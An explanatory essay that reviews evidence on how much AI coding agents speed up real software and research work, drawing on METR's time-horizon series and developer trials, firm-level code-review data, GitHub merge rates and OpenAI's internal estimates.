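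The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, names GPT-6 Astra among them, citing The Information, and gives a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. From 2019 to early 2025, task length doubled every seven months on average.

In this series, the trend is more certain than the level, the reverse of the maintainer study. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error shifts all the models by the same factor, so it doesn't change the slope. The series also includes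 many more models than the five that METR's maintainers reviewed.

Progress was slower on work that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

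Even so, the evaluation designs are getting better. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with none of the designs being useful, unless the bar is lower than the standard a design must meet for METR to use it. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

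Other organisations have seen a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's real work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

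## Evidence from developers at work, and how far it explains the slowdown

METR offered its explanation of the two conflicting results as a hypothesis. The agent's pass rate suggested that the core logic of the trial's issues wasn't unusually hard for the model, so much of the time AI saved on the logic must have gone into everything else a merge requires.

Some older experiments fit this account. Becker and colleagues mention one that found a 56% speedup when developers used AI to write a very basic web server. The developers could see the tests their server had to pass, so they knew when they were done. The task probably also resembled a lot of the model's training data, which could explain the speedup just as well.

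### How much repair work can explain

METR's repair estimates allow a rough check. The average issue took a developer 78 minutes, and METR estimated that the average agent submission needed 42 minutes of repair. A developer who spent time only on the repair would save 36 minutes. A 19% slowdown, however, adds about 15 minutes, for a total of 93. Repairs take up 42 of those, so the other 51 must have gone into prompting, waiting, reading output and abandoned attempts.

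This is only an illustration, since it applies the trial's average slowdown to a small set of its issues. But it suggests that unmergeable code reduces the time saved, and causes a loss only if repairs take longer than doing the whole issue by hand. METR's 42-minute figure for repairs may be too low, because its staff could see the human solution, while a developer would first have to find the faults. Even so, repairs would have to take nearly twice that long to eliminate the saving.

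The trial's screen recordings don't quite show developers mainly repairing finished submissions. Developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, or about 8 and 4 minutes of a 93-minute issue. Some repair work, such as writing a missing test, would probably look like ordinary coding in the recordings. But the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they must have spent some time on output they never used.

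They also worked with the AI interactively, mostly through the chat and agent features in Cursor, while METR's agent worked alone and had one attempt. A developer who is watching can ask for missing documentation or stop a bad idea early, which should leave fewer flaws to repair at the end, but has to stay attentive throughout. An agent working alone needs little attention until it finishes, when all the flaws in its work have to be dealt with at once. The trial measured the time taken by supervised work, not by the unattended work whose flaws METR's review measured.

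Developers were also free to ignore the AI on any issue. If they cared only about speed, a persistent slowdown means that they misjudged when it was helping, as their own estimates after the trial suggest.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. The table lists all five likely causes and some of the rest.

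| Possible cause | Evidence from the trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers expected too much of AI | They forecast a 24% saving and later believed they had saved 20% | Likely |
| Developers knew the code very well | The slowdown was larger on issues they knew better | Likely |
| The projects were large and complex | Developers said AI did worse in such projects, which were ten years old on average | Likely |
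| AI output was unreliable | Most developers reported making major changes to AI code | Likely |
| AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | Developers reported this | Likely |
| AI led developers to do more than the issue needed | AI-allowed issues had 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, but developers who reported doing extra work slowed down less | Unclear |
| Developers overused AI because of the study | Those who reported overuse slowed down about as much as the others | Unclear |
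| Developers lacked practice with the tools | Those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much, and 30 to 50 hours of use brought no clear improvement | Unclear |
| Developers preferred less effort to more speed | Some found working with AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor | Unclear |
| AI-assisted pull requests were worse | Developers spent about as long on changes after review, and quality looked similar | Unclear |
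| The code editor was unfamiliar | Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer | Unlikely |

The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from any single row, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably and much of the evidence comes from what developers told them.

Unreliable output and missing project knowledge fit METR's hypothesis well, because both would leave a developer with work to finish. AI-assisted pull requests needed little extra work after review, which is also compatible with the hypothesis if developers had already fixed the problems before submitting. If the code had no problems to fix, the hypothesis is doubtful. The post-review times don't show which was the case.

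Familiarity with the code instead makes the human faster, so even a fairly useful AI may not save time. Suppose an issue takes its maintainer 78 minutes without AI and 93 minutes with it, while a newcomer would need three hours without AI and 93 minutes with it. The same tool would then nearly halve the newcomer's time. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the newcomer's repairs would also take longer. Becker and colleagues accordingly say that their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

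The result might also differ in another trial. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates the results of further trials by assuming that the effect of AI varies between them as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The 95% interval runs from 55% less task time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. If that assumption is roughly right for AI, it would not be surprising for one trial to find a slowdown and another a large speedup.

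### METR's later experiments

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment to update the result. It involved 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The design was similar, but the new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Many open-source developers had also moved by then to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do much more of a task on their own than the tools most developers used in the first trial.

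The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR published these figures in February 2026 and warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's effect on these developers.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part for this reason, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The missing tasks were therefore the ones where AI helped most. If AI halved the time for a third of a developer's work and made no difference to the rest, it would save a sixth of the total time. But if the developer withheld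 that third, the experiment would show no time saved.

METR thought the estimates were probably a lower bound on the speedup for this reason. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to accept the restriction. Other problems could have distorted the results in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long any one task had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work, including the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI. If so, the difference in hours is hard to interpret. METR had found the agent's own submissions lacking in tests and documentation too.

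METR's interviews suggested a larger speedup than in early 2025, but the measured change is weak evidence of the speedup's size. It is also weak evidence about mergeability, because the models, the tools and the mix of tasks had all changed.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which no participant had to work without AI. Every participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

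Since METR set the task, nobody could hold back the issues where AI would help most. But the 1.8 figure compares one model with another, so it would be the same whether Opus 4.6 made people much faster than working alone or a little slower. The goal was also to shorten running time, which a program can measure. The pilot is good evidence that newer models help people more on that kind of task, but it doesn't show how they would do on work that has to satisfy a maintainer.

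### Firms and public projects

Companies have been adopting these tools anyway, and their records cover far more work than any experiment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on 718 firms from Jellyfish, which makes software that tracks engineering teams' activity. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it or never did. This isolates the effect of AI only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without it. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the time a firm takes to approve new software depends on things like legal and security checks that have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

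After adopting AI agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but they didn't mark significantly more tasks or projects as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. The estimates for finished work were slightly positive, and for agents they rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no change in how long the tasks should have taken, so it doesn't appear that firms were taking on bigger tasks, which a simple count would miss. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with developers writing much more code but releasing less new software than the extra code would suggest.

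Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. When developers used agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The French site Developpez.com, in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, puts the increase in review time at 49% and says requests for revisions nearly doubled. It also says slower review cancelled the gains entirely, but that claim is stronger than the estimate supports, since the estimate allows for up to 12% more finished work.

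This looks a lot like METR's hypothesis at the scale of a company, where developers write code faster but it takes longer to be accepted. A queue can also form simply because the same number of reviewers receive more code, even if the code is as good as before. The increase in revisions suggests that something about the code changed too. Larger pull requests probably don't explain the increase, because 30% more lines in 23% more pull requests makes each one only about 6% longer on average.

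Public projects seem to accept agents' code more often than the maintainers in METR's study did. The AIDev dataset collects pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, and projects merged 71% of the 33,596 in its subset from more popular repositories. In METR's study, maintainers judged only about 21% of all attempts acceptable, before METR adjusted for strict reviewing.

The two figures measure different things. On GitHub, people choose which tasks to give an agent and can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. They can also ask for changes, or make them by hand, and the pull request still counts as merged. METR's maintainers judged single attempts at tasks that nobody had chosen to suit the agent. Projects also differ in how much they demand, and the person who merges the code may be the one who asked the agent for it. So a 71% merge rate is evidence that agents are useful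 to people who pick the tasks and check the results. It doesn't show how likely an agent's first attempt is to be mergeable, and merged code may still need fixing later.

Standards could also change, though METR thought it fairly unlikely that documentation and style would matter less once AI agents do the maintenance, because both generally become more useful as a project grows. It considered the possibility because agents remember more than people and work faster and more cheaply.

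### OpenAI's internal work

OpenAI has published some of the most recent figures on agents doing real work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall research progress to lag behind those measures because research has many other bottlenecks. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), covers where the agents' performance is still uneven.

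According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates give a very rough 50% time horizon if each range is placed at its geometric midpoint and METR's curve is drawn through the two points. The horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest benchmark series. The gap in the length of the horizon is much larger, since the best models in that series can finish tasks about a working week long.

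Part of that difference may come from how the two organisations count human time. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, two hours on its scale would be 10 to 36 hours on METR's, and the upper end of that range could explain nearly all of the difference. OpenAI's employees may also be giving agents harder work as the agents improve, in which case the success rates understate the progress.

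Using coding agents takes money as well as hours of human effort. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

The agents' success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimates it at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Under METR's hypothesis, agents should do worst on work that a program can't check. But engineers can test serving code for correct output and measure its speed. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be ordinary engineering failures, which a good set of tests would catch.
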